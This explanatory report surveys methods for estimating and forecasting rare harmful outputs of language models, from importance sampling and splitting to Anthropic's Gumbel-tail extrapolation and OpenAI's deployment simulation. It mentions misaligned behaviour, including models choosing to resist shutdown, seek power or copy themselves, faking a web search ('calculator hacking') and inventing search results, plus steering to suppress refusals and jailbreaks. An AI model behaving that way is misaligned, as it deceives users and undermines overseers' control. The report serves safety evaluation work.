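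Bounding the failure rate in the rest of the traffic at 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 draws with no failures. For a fixed budget, the most precise design allocates draws to each part in proportion to its share of traffic times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. In this example, about three quarters of the draws should go to the ordinary traffic, although it produces only 9% of the failures. The team would need 1.4 million draws to estimate the total failure rate to within 10%, compared with 9.1 million for plain sampling.

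That is about a sixfold saving, far below the hundredfold saving for the risky part alone. If the ordinary traffic failed only once in 100 million responses, the saving would be about 58-fold. But the team would have to assume that rate, because confirming it would take 300 million clean draws. Stratified sampling is therefore most useful when the team has independent reason to believe that the filter catches nearly every prompt that could cause the failure.

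### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual answers. The team samples from a second model that fails more often, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If p(x) is the original model's probability of answer x and q(x) is the second model's, the estimate from n answers is

estimated probability = (1/n) · Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

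where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to a prompt with probability 1 in 10,000 and the second model with probability 1 in 10. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the second model, each one counts as 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 13%. Sampling the original model directly would take more than half a million answers to reach the same error.

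Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the second model by steering the first. They recorded the first model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) for harmful and harmless requests, and used the average difference between the two sets as a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often. To keep the steered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

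Angell and colleagues tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with tokens sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For most requests, importance sampling with 1,000 answers agreed with plain sampling with 10,000. Overall, they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also tested two of the models on leading questions designed to prompt flattery or invented facts, and the method helped most where those failures were rarest.

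The saving is much smaller than in the ideal example because steering makes some harmful answers far more likely and others hardly more likely at all. This unevenness can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of the 1-in-10,000 probability comes from a kind of harmful answer that the steered model gives only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples would miss it 99.5% of the time and give an estimate of half the true probability. In the other 0.5% of runs, the estimate would be about a hundred times too high. The average over many runs would be correct, but a team would normally do only one.

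Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only for requests where plain sampling had produced at least one harmful answer, and they left the rest out of the comparison. A harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples. One of their estimates for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no experiment of this size could confirm.

Each of these figures is an elicitation probability for one exact wording, and it can change greatly when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewrites. A team that measured only the original would have learned almost nothing about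 how the model responds to the same request in other words.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outside testers don't. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can work with the model's answers alone. A program cuts off an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme answers. The researchers repeated this with increasingly strong rules, then combined all the runs using a statistical method that removes the effect of the rules.

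Dorman and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, by having it continue one fixed opening for 100 tokens. They estimated how often the result would be very hard to read, according to a standard readability score, and how often the model would write a very likely or very unlikely continuation. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million plain samples, which used about as many tokens as their method. Their method could estimate the rates of results orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect, and its relative error ranges were much narrower for the rarest results. However, doubling the length of the runs changed some of those estimates by nearly their full value, so they consider the estimates reliable only to roughly the right order of magnitude.

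The test involved no harmful behaviour, but it showed that these methods can also reveal what a rare failure looks like. Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned this repetition a fairly high probability once it had begun. A developer could use such examples to build a filter for the failure.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of responses reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on for five levels, the probability of reaching the fifth is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

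The team starts with 1,000 random inputs and scores the severity of each response. The score exceeded by the top 100 becomes the first level. The team then makes small random changes to those 100 inputs, keeping only changes whose responses stay above the first level, until it has 1,000 inputs again. The top 100 of these set the second level. The team repeats this until the level reaches the severity of the failure being studied, then multiplies together the proportions of inputs that passed each level to estimate the failure rate.

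With N samples per level and a proportion pᵢ at each level, the approximate relative error is

√( Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (N · pᵢ) )

For five levels of 10% and 1,000 samples per level, the relative standard error is √(5 × 0.9 / 100), or 21%. This takes about 5,000 samples in total, while plain sampling would need about 2.2 million for the same precision. With only 5,000 plain samples, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be just 5%.

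The formula assumes independent samples, but many inputs at the later levels are slight variations on the same few survivors. If 1,000 such inputs gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error would rise to about 39%. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse, since underestimating every proportion by a fifth would make the final estimate only a third of the true rate.

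Splitting also requires a score that rises on the way to the failure. Response length is a good example, since a response must pass 10,000 tokens to reach 20,000. But an agent may delete a customer's files without doing anything mildly wrong first, so the early levels could easily discard the inputs that lead to the deletion.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a splitting method called RARETRAP to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The method needs only prompts and responses, so they could apply it to commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the responses at each stage reached the next level, and about a third of those at the last level reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate was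 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would be expected to produce about one such response in the same number of samples.

RARETRAP's rates are averages over artificial inputs. A program turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, guided by how a small "surrogate" model represents tokens, and the result is often unlike anything a user would write. The choice of surrogate has a large effect on the rates. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5% of the prompts based on its own tokens and to 0.93% of those based on Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. If the surrogate is fixed, the figures can still show which of two models is more prone to the behaviour on the same prompts.

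Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. In every case, the average of the five runs was within plain sampling's 95% interval. They also mention estimates from as few as 200 responses, but these were for behaviours that occurred at least 10% of the time, so plain sampling was enough. The lowest rate in their main experiments was about 1 in 4,300. They make no claim about accuracy at rates well below those they checked.

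### Splitting unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to answers that the model is still writing. The model writes many answers to one prompt and pauses at fixed points. At each pause, a program sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in small groups and drops some from large groups.

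Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001. Ten look as if they might become harmful and 990 look ordinary. The program replaces them with 500 copies from each group. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each of their 500 copies gets a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of these copies end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

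Poor grouping increases the chance error, but the estimate is still correct on average because the original model generates every token and each group keeps its total weight. In the main test, TinyStories-33M continued one story opening, and the failure was a toxic continuation. Liu and colleagues did 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. In the table, the gain is the number of plain samples that one of a method's samples replaces. The first row and the gain for Angell and colleagues' method follow from the formula for plain sampling.

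| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |

The best version grouped early drafts by the model's activations and later ones by their toxicity score. Its average differed from the reference rate of 1.24 by only 4%, which overstates its accuracy because both figures are uncertain. The standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate, so even the average of 40 runs had a standard error of about 25%. The reference rate is uncertain by a similar amount because it came from about a million plain samples that contained only roughly 13 failures.

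Angell and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling by this measure, despite a 10- to 20-fold saving in their own tests. Those tests used a different model and a different failure, and researchers may not tune a competing method as carefully as their own. Still, a team shouldn't count on a saving that someone else measured on another task.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run. The reference rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The first two rates are high enough for plain sampling, which would have had typical errors of 19% and 16% in a single run, while the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by about 20% from run to run. The ensemble was clearly more precise than plain sampling only at 0.25%,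 where its estimates varied by 27% and those from plain sampling would have varied by 62%. These figures are rough because there were only five runs per case.

The method can also reuse its samples if a team later changes its definition of a failure. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The weighted ensemble versions that used activations estimated the new rate to within about 2% from the same samples. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its second model had been steered towards the original, narrower kind of failure.

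### Estimating from activations

A model's activations contain information that its answer doesn't, such as whether an input almost made it produce a different token. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used this information in their 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model that always chooses its most likely next token would produce one particular rare token when given random inputs.

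*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the methods that Wu and Hilton introduced. Two search for inputs that make the model produce a target token, then weight the results, as in importance sampling. The third, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such inputs. It splits the activations for each input into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines each of the first parts with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the token.

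For example, suppose the token appears only when two unusual conditions occur together, one in each part, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs will contain one case of each on average, but if the conditions are independent, it will almost certainly contain no input with both. With one case of each, combining the parts still produces one success in a million combinations, which is the correct rate. If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is a thousand times too low. In practice, Parulekar and Liu found that the method usually overestimated rates, most of all for the rarest tokens.

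Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the activations. It starts from a distribution fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs. The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target token when the severity score is above zero. The method then moves the activations in small steps through successive severity levels, without needing to find text that would produce them.

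Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions of random tokens and used target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The two input-search methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than Wu and Hilton's third method on the one- and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the third method did better because it tended to overestimate.

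One of these penalties, the Itakura–Saito loss, shows how large the difference can be. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu proposed a version that stays finite. A safety team may well prefer a method that errs on the high side, but that method's estimates aren't upper bounds, because it could still underestimate the rate for a new model.

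Splitting was less biased than the method it was compared with, but its errors varied more from token to token and it needs more computation. Some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the extremes of the real one. It can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

Another successor by Wilson Wu, Hilton and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), uses no samples. According to Parulekar and Liu, it approximates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, and can beat plain sampling even for some rare events. But it applies to simple networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

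The activation methods estimate a rate over inputs, which is closer to what a developer needs than a probability for one prompt. But the inputs are random strings, and the "failure" is a single output token. Most harmful behaviour depends on the meaning of a whole answer or on a series of actions, and nobody has yet shown that these methods can estimate how often it occurs in a large model.

### Checking and using the estimates

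Checking a rare-event method against plain sampling requires drawing the samples that the method is meant to avoid. The table shows the lowest failure rates the checks could test, assuming a useful comparison needs at least ten expected failures.

| Source | Probability measured over | Plain samples used as a check | Rate that gives ten expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | answers to one request | 10,000 per request | 1 in 1,000 |
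| Liu and colleagues, toxic stories | answers to one prompt | 1.05 million | 1 in 105,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | continuations of one opening | 4.2 million | 1 in 420,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | random strings of tokens | 4.3 billion | 1 in 430 million |

The checks at the lowest rates took too much compute for all but tiny models. A developer with a large model could first try a method on a failure that occurs about once in 10,000 answers, where 100,000 plain samples would give a useful comparison. It could also repeat the method several times, since a large difference between runs would show that a single estimate isn't reliable. Neither check would reveal a kind of failure that the method misses in every run, and the grader's false alarms would distort the result just as they do in plain sampling.

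Accurate elicitation probabilities give the failure rate in use only if the prompts represent the traffic. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic and spends 500 importance samples on each. The average of the 1,000 estimates would be a good measure of the rate if every prompt had a small chance of causing a failure. But if one prompt in 100,000 causes nearly all the failures, the sample has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and the developer would need to extrapolate from the prompts it did test.

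## Extrapolating from a test to a larger deployment

A test can provide evidence about failures even if none occurred. If some prompts had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer but didn't produce one, a larger set of prompts from the same source probably contains some that are riskier. In February 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses these near misses to forecast how risky the worst prompt (they call prompts "queries") will be in a much larger set. Unlike the sampling methods in the previous section, this method doesn't need to produce any of the failures it forecasts.

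### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The team starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query. It can sample many answers to each query and count the harmful ones. If the harmful output is one fixed sentence, the team can instead calculate that sentence's exact probability from the model's token probabilities.

The team then converts each probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

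score = −log(−log p)

| Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 0.1% | −1.93 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 10% | −0.83 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.25 |

The score has no upper or lower limit, so a team can extend a straight line through the scores any distance without forecasting a probability above 100%.

Next, the team takes the ten highest scores and estimates what share of all queries would score higher than each one. This share is the survival probability, S. In a test of 1,000 queries it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. The team fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

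log S = a · score + b

A deployment of n queries should contain about one query from the riskiest 1/n of all queries. To find the score Q that marks off this group, the team sets S to 1/n, which gives log(1/n) = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b) / a

Equation 5 of the paper has the sign of b reversed, though the line before it is correct.

Suppose the fitted line gives a score of −1.9 for the top 1% of queries and −1.5 for the top 0.1%. Then a is −5.76 and b is −15.54, and the score rises by 0.4 with every tenfold increase in queries.

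| Queries | Share of queries above the score | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −1.1 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | −0.7 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | −0.3 | 26% |

A team that tested 1,000 queries and found a highest elicitation probability of about 1% would forecast a highest probability of 13% for a deployment of 100,000 queries. If the sign of b were reversed, the formula would give 99%.

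Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores, so the researchers call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink regularly as developers train it for longer. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

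### Three forecasts from one line

The last column gives forecasts of the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. This risk matters most when an attacker can find an effective query and repeat it. If a query produces a failure 13% of the time, 20 attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the team uses the line in reverse, starting with a score and finding the corresponding share of queries. In the example, about one query in 46,000 would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and one in 46 million above 50%.

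Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Anthropic's researchers forecast it by simulation. They drew n elicitation probabilities at random, ordinary ones from the test results and extreme ones from the fitted line, and put them into this formula.

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. In the example, the worst single query fails only 13% of the time, but the riskiest 1% of 100,000 queries would together produce about six failures, so the aggregate risk is above 99%. Aggregate risk is close to 100% whether the expected number of failures is six or six hundred, so a developer that wants a failure rate should average the simulated probabilities instead.

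### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

The largest experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers discarded any query that contained a key word from the answer. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each (the model before its training as an assistant), calculating the probability that each model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

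They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the queries follow a normal distribution. Such a fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which may be a poor guide to the riskiest ones. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250, for the log-normal fit. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must have raised their average. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

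The advantage depended on the size of the test. The table shows the average errors in forecasts of the worst of 50,000 queries, expressed as factors.

| Queries tested | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157 | 177 |
| 200 | 66 | 183 |
| 500 | 51 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 181 |

In a test of only 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is probably not extreme enough for the straight line to hold, and the Gumbel-tail method is hardly better than the simpler log-normal fit. A larger test improves the Gumbel-tail method but not the log-normal fit. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but Anthropic's summary of the research cites the better result for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, which was 86%.

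These errors matter less than their size suggests, because one exact sentence is a very unlikely answer to most queries. Some of the true probabilities were around 1 in 10^30 or lower, and mistaking 10^−30 for 10^−28 counts as an error of 2, though the difference wouldn't matter to a developer. The average errors were all below 0.02 when measured as plain differences between probabilities. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the line has roughly the right shape than that the method can warn a developer of a risk worth acting on.

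The other two forecasts were more accurate. For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of the key word once the model had begun the harmful sentence. They set thresholds between 10% and 90%, chosen so that a test was unlikely to include a query that exceeded them. The forecast frequencies were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with thousands for the log-normal fit. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this way. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were wrong by a factor of about 19 on average, compared with over 300 for the log-normal fit.

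### Forecasts from sampled answers

A real attacker would accept any correct instructions, not just one particular sentence. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where harmful answers were scarce, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. They excluded any substance for which at least one query in a first set of 100 had reached an elicitation probability of 50%.

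Forecasts of the worst-query risk in sets of up to 10,000 queries, based on tests of up to 1,000, had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When no test query reached 50% but a later one did, the method forecast this 75% of the time. This is better evidence for practical use than the main experiment because the failure is closer to the real one and the probabilities are large enough to matter. However, the extrapolation is shorter.

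Sampling also adds chance errors to the elicitation probabilities, and extending the line can magnify them. In the worked example, with 100 answers, one more harmful answer would raise the measured elicitation probability at the top 0.1% from 1% to 2%, and the forecast for 100,000 queries from 11% to 26%.

Selecting the highest measurements makes this worse. Suppose all 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. By chance, about 18 of them will give four or more harmful answers in 100, so the ten highest will almost certainly all measure 4% or more. The fitted line would then imply riskier queries that don't exist. To avoid most of this error, the team could sample those ten queries again and use only the new answers. If the team were unsure how the queries ranked, it would need to resample more than ten.

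Testing 1,000 queries 100 times each also takes 100,000 answers. The team could have used those answers to try 100,000 different queries, which is better for estimating the failure rate but not the worst-query risk. Repeated sampling is more worthwhile when the deployment is much larger than any test the team could run.

Anthropic's researchers suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest and using importance sampling for the rest. Angell and colleagues have since combined importance sampling with extreme value theory. They report that elicitation probabilities measured on one set of queries accurately predicted the average and worst harm on queries they had not tested.

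### Misaligned choices and the search for attacks

The method doesn't require hostile queries. In another experiment, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its product. Each gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a field such as medicine or sales and a tone such as patient or authoritative. The model then answered 107 two-option questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for an update. In each question, one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would pick this misaligned option under a given system prompt.

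Across all the questions, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Anthropic's summary features this result, but these averages include questions for which a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative. A developer would need a forecast when no system prompt in the test had done so, and for those questions the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods were about equally good at forecasting averages over sets of ten questions. The Gumbel-tail method was far better at forecasting what share of system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned option. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal fit.

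The questions were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

They also used the forecasts to decide how to search for attacks. A tester with a fixed computing budget could have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer, probably better ones. In 223 such comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified the model that would find the riskier query 63% of the time, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain is modest, and a tester who chooses wrongly loses only some computing time.

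None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about three powers of ten. The researchers argue that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But with a test of 1,000 queries, the line is fitted only between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, which is one power of ten, and forecasting for a billion queries would extend it by another six. The further the line is extended, the more any error in its slope distorts the forecast.

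### Why the forecasts are usually too high

An unbiased method would forecast too low half the time. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases for dangerous instructions and 24% for the two-option questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a revised version of their paper on predictable failures, shows that some of this bias toward high forecasts comes from how the method places the ten points.

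The method assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. The actual share varies from test to test, depending on how extreme the riskiest query happens to be. The share averages 1 in 1,001, but the method uses its logarithm, and the average logarithm corresponds to about 1 in 1,800. The highest score is therefore usually rarer than the method assumes. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. Treating the top scores as more common than they are makes scores appear to rise too quickly with the number of queries.

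Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the bias for a perfectly straight tail. With ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast score is too high on average by about nine-tenths of the rise that a tenfold increase in queries would bring, or about 0.37 in the worked example. If the true score at the top 0.001% was −0.7, the average forecast would be about −0.33, which corresponds to a worst-query risk of 25% instead of 13%.

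Schwarzer and Niekum derive different positions for the points that remove this bias completely if the tail is straight. No choice of positions removes the chance error from having only ten points. They also point out that the bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A team that wants a margin should correct the forecast first and then add a margin of known size.

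The tail may also be curved. Suppose the score in the example rises by 0.4 with each tenfold increase up to the top 0.1%, but by only 0.3 and then 0.2 with the next two. The worst of 100,000 queries then has an elicitation probability of 7%, about half the 13% a straight line would give. If the score rises by 0.5 and then 0.6 instead, the true figure is 22%, so the straight line's estimate is too low. The ten points from the test can't reliably show which way the tail will bend further out.

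### When the test lacks a kind of query

The method's forecast can also be far too low, most seriously when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of query. Suppose that in the worked example one query in 20,000 uses a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the team would still forecast a worst-query risk of 13%. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five, and the true worst-query risk would be 90%.

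A better formula wouldn't solve this, because the other queries contain no information about the jailbreak. The forecast would be wrong even if the ten points fit the line perfectly. It therefore depends on the test containing every kind of query that could be the riskiest in use, which is hard for a team studying unknown failures to check.

This is probably common with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low, even though this was less than a tenfold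 increase in prompts.

The results may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic's queries were probably more alike than the prompts of thousands of strangers. One model wrote them, following one set of instructions for each substance. The offensive-word measure is crude, since a reply can begin with such a word and be harmless, but it shows that a developer shouldn't count on the method to err on the safe side.

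The problem gets worse when test queries differ from real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. The difference may affect too few queries to change those measures much, but those few may be the riskiest.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

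A model's failures can become easier to predict because the model fails more often. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a task's score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that task's risk.

They tested it on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which was told to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Most attempts were moderately difficult, but about 0.3% were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training, so forecasts that had typically been wrong by a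 factor of over 50 were now wrong by a factor of less than two. Ordinary training to lower the risk and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

The improvement has limited use, because the same training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast matters little when the risk is that low. Ordinary safety training lowered the risk by about as much.

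A gentler version, designed to leave the model almost unchanged, is a fairer test of whether predictability can be trained separately from safety. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halved the typical error on the logarithmic scale in both cases. The forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of WildChat prompts held out of training. The models still answered normally, whereas the main version and ordinary safety training had both ruined the models' replies in earlier runs on these prompts.

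The approach also worked outside language models, though it stood out less from ordinary training. For a program learning to cross a grid with occasional traps, training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers added a statistical correction to both, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

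The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The risk score covered only the first token of a reply, so training could lower it by moving failures to later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

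The training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks, and forecasting was meant to avoid the work of collecting them. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful to a developer that needs many forecasts from small tests and can use the same training for all of them. They evaluated it only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training, so there is no evidence yet that it would help with a kind of failure missing from the training tasks as well.

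## Forecasting rates from past traffic and checking them after release

A forecast from a small test can be far too low if the test lacks a kind of query that users send. A developer whose previous model is in use can partly avoid this, because its users have supplied millions of real queries. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers a random sample of the messages sent to the old one. The share of bad answers is the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the rate in real use a few weeks after release.

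### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast GPT-5.4's failures, they randomly sampled users' messages to GPT-5.2, kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking then checked each reply for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as hate or extremism, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

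The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation. If a user asked about a tax form and then asked a follow-up question, GPT-5.4 would receive GPT-5.2's first answer and write only the second. The user never reads that second answer, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

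They also searched the new replies for misbehaviour that was not on their list. In a retrospective trial, this method would have found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search) before release. They knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic from that period. Finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is only weak evidence that the method would find others.

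The team then froze the forecasts and the graders' instructions, and after release ran the same graders on real traffic. For GPT-5.4, that traffic was about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks of use. The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main forecasts were therefore made blind, but not entirely in advance. The team produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

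### Smoothing and scoring

The researchers mostly measure accuracy by the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the actual rate is 5 or 20 per 100,000.

This ratio is infinite if one of the rates is zero, so they smoothed every rate. For K flagged answers out of N, they used

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

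which is the mean of the posterior under a Jeffreys prior. No flags in 200,000 answers gives 0.25 per 100,000, and one flag gives 0.75. A single flagged answer can therefore triple a very low rate, so a multiplicative error of 3 means little for the rarest behaviours.

For their registered tests, they used the logarithmic score, averaged over all the answers:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

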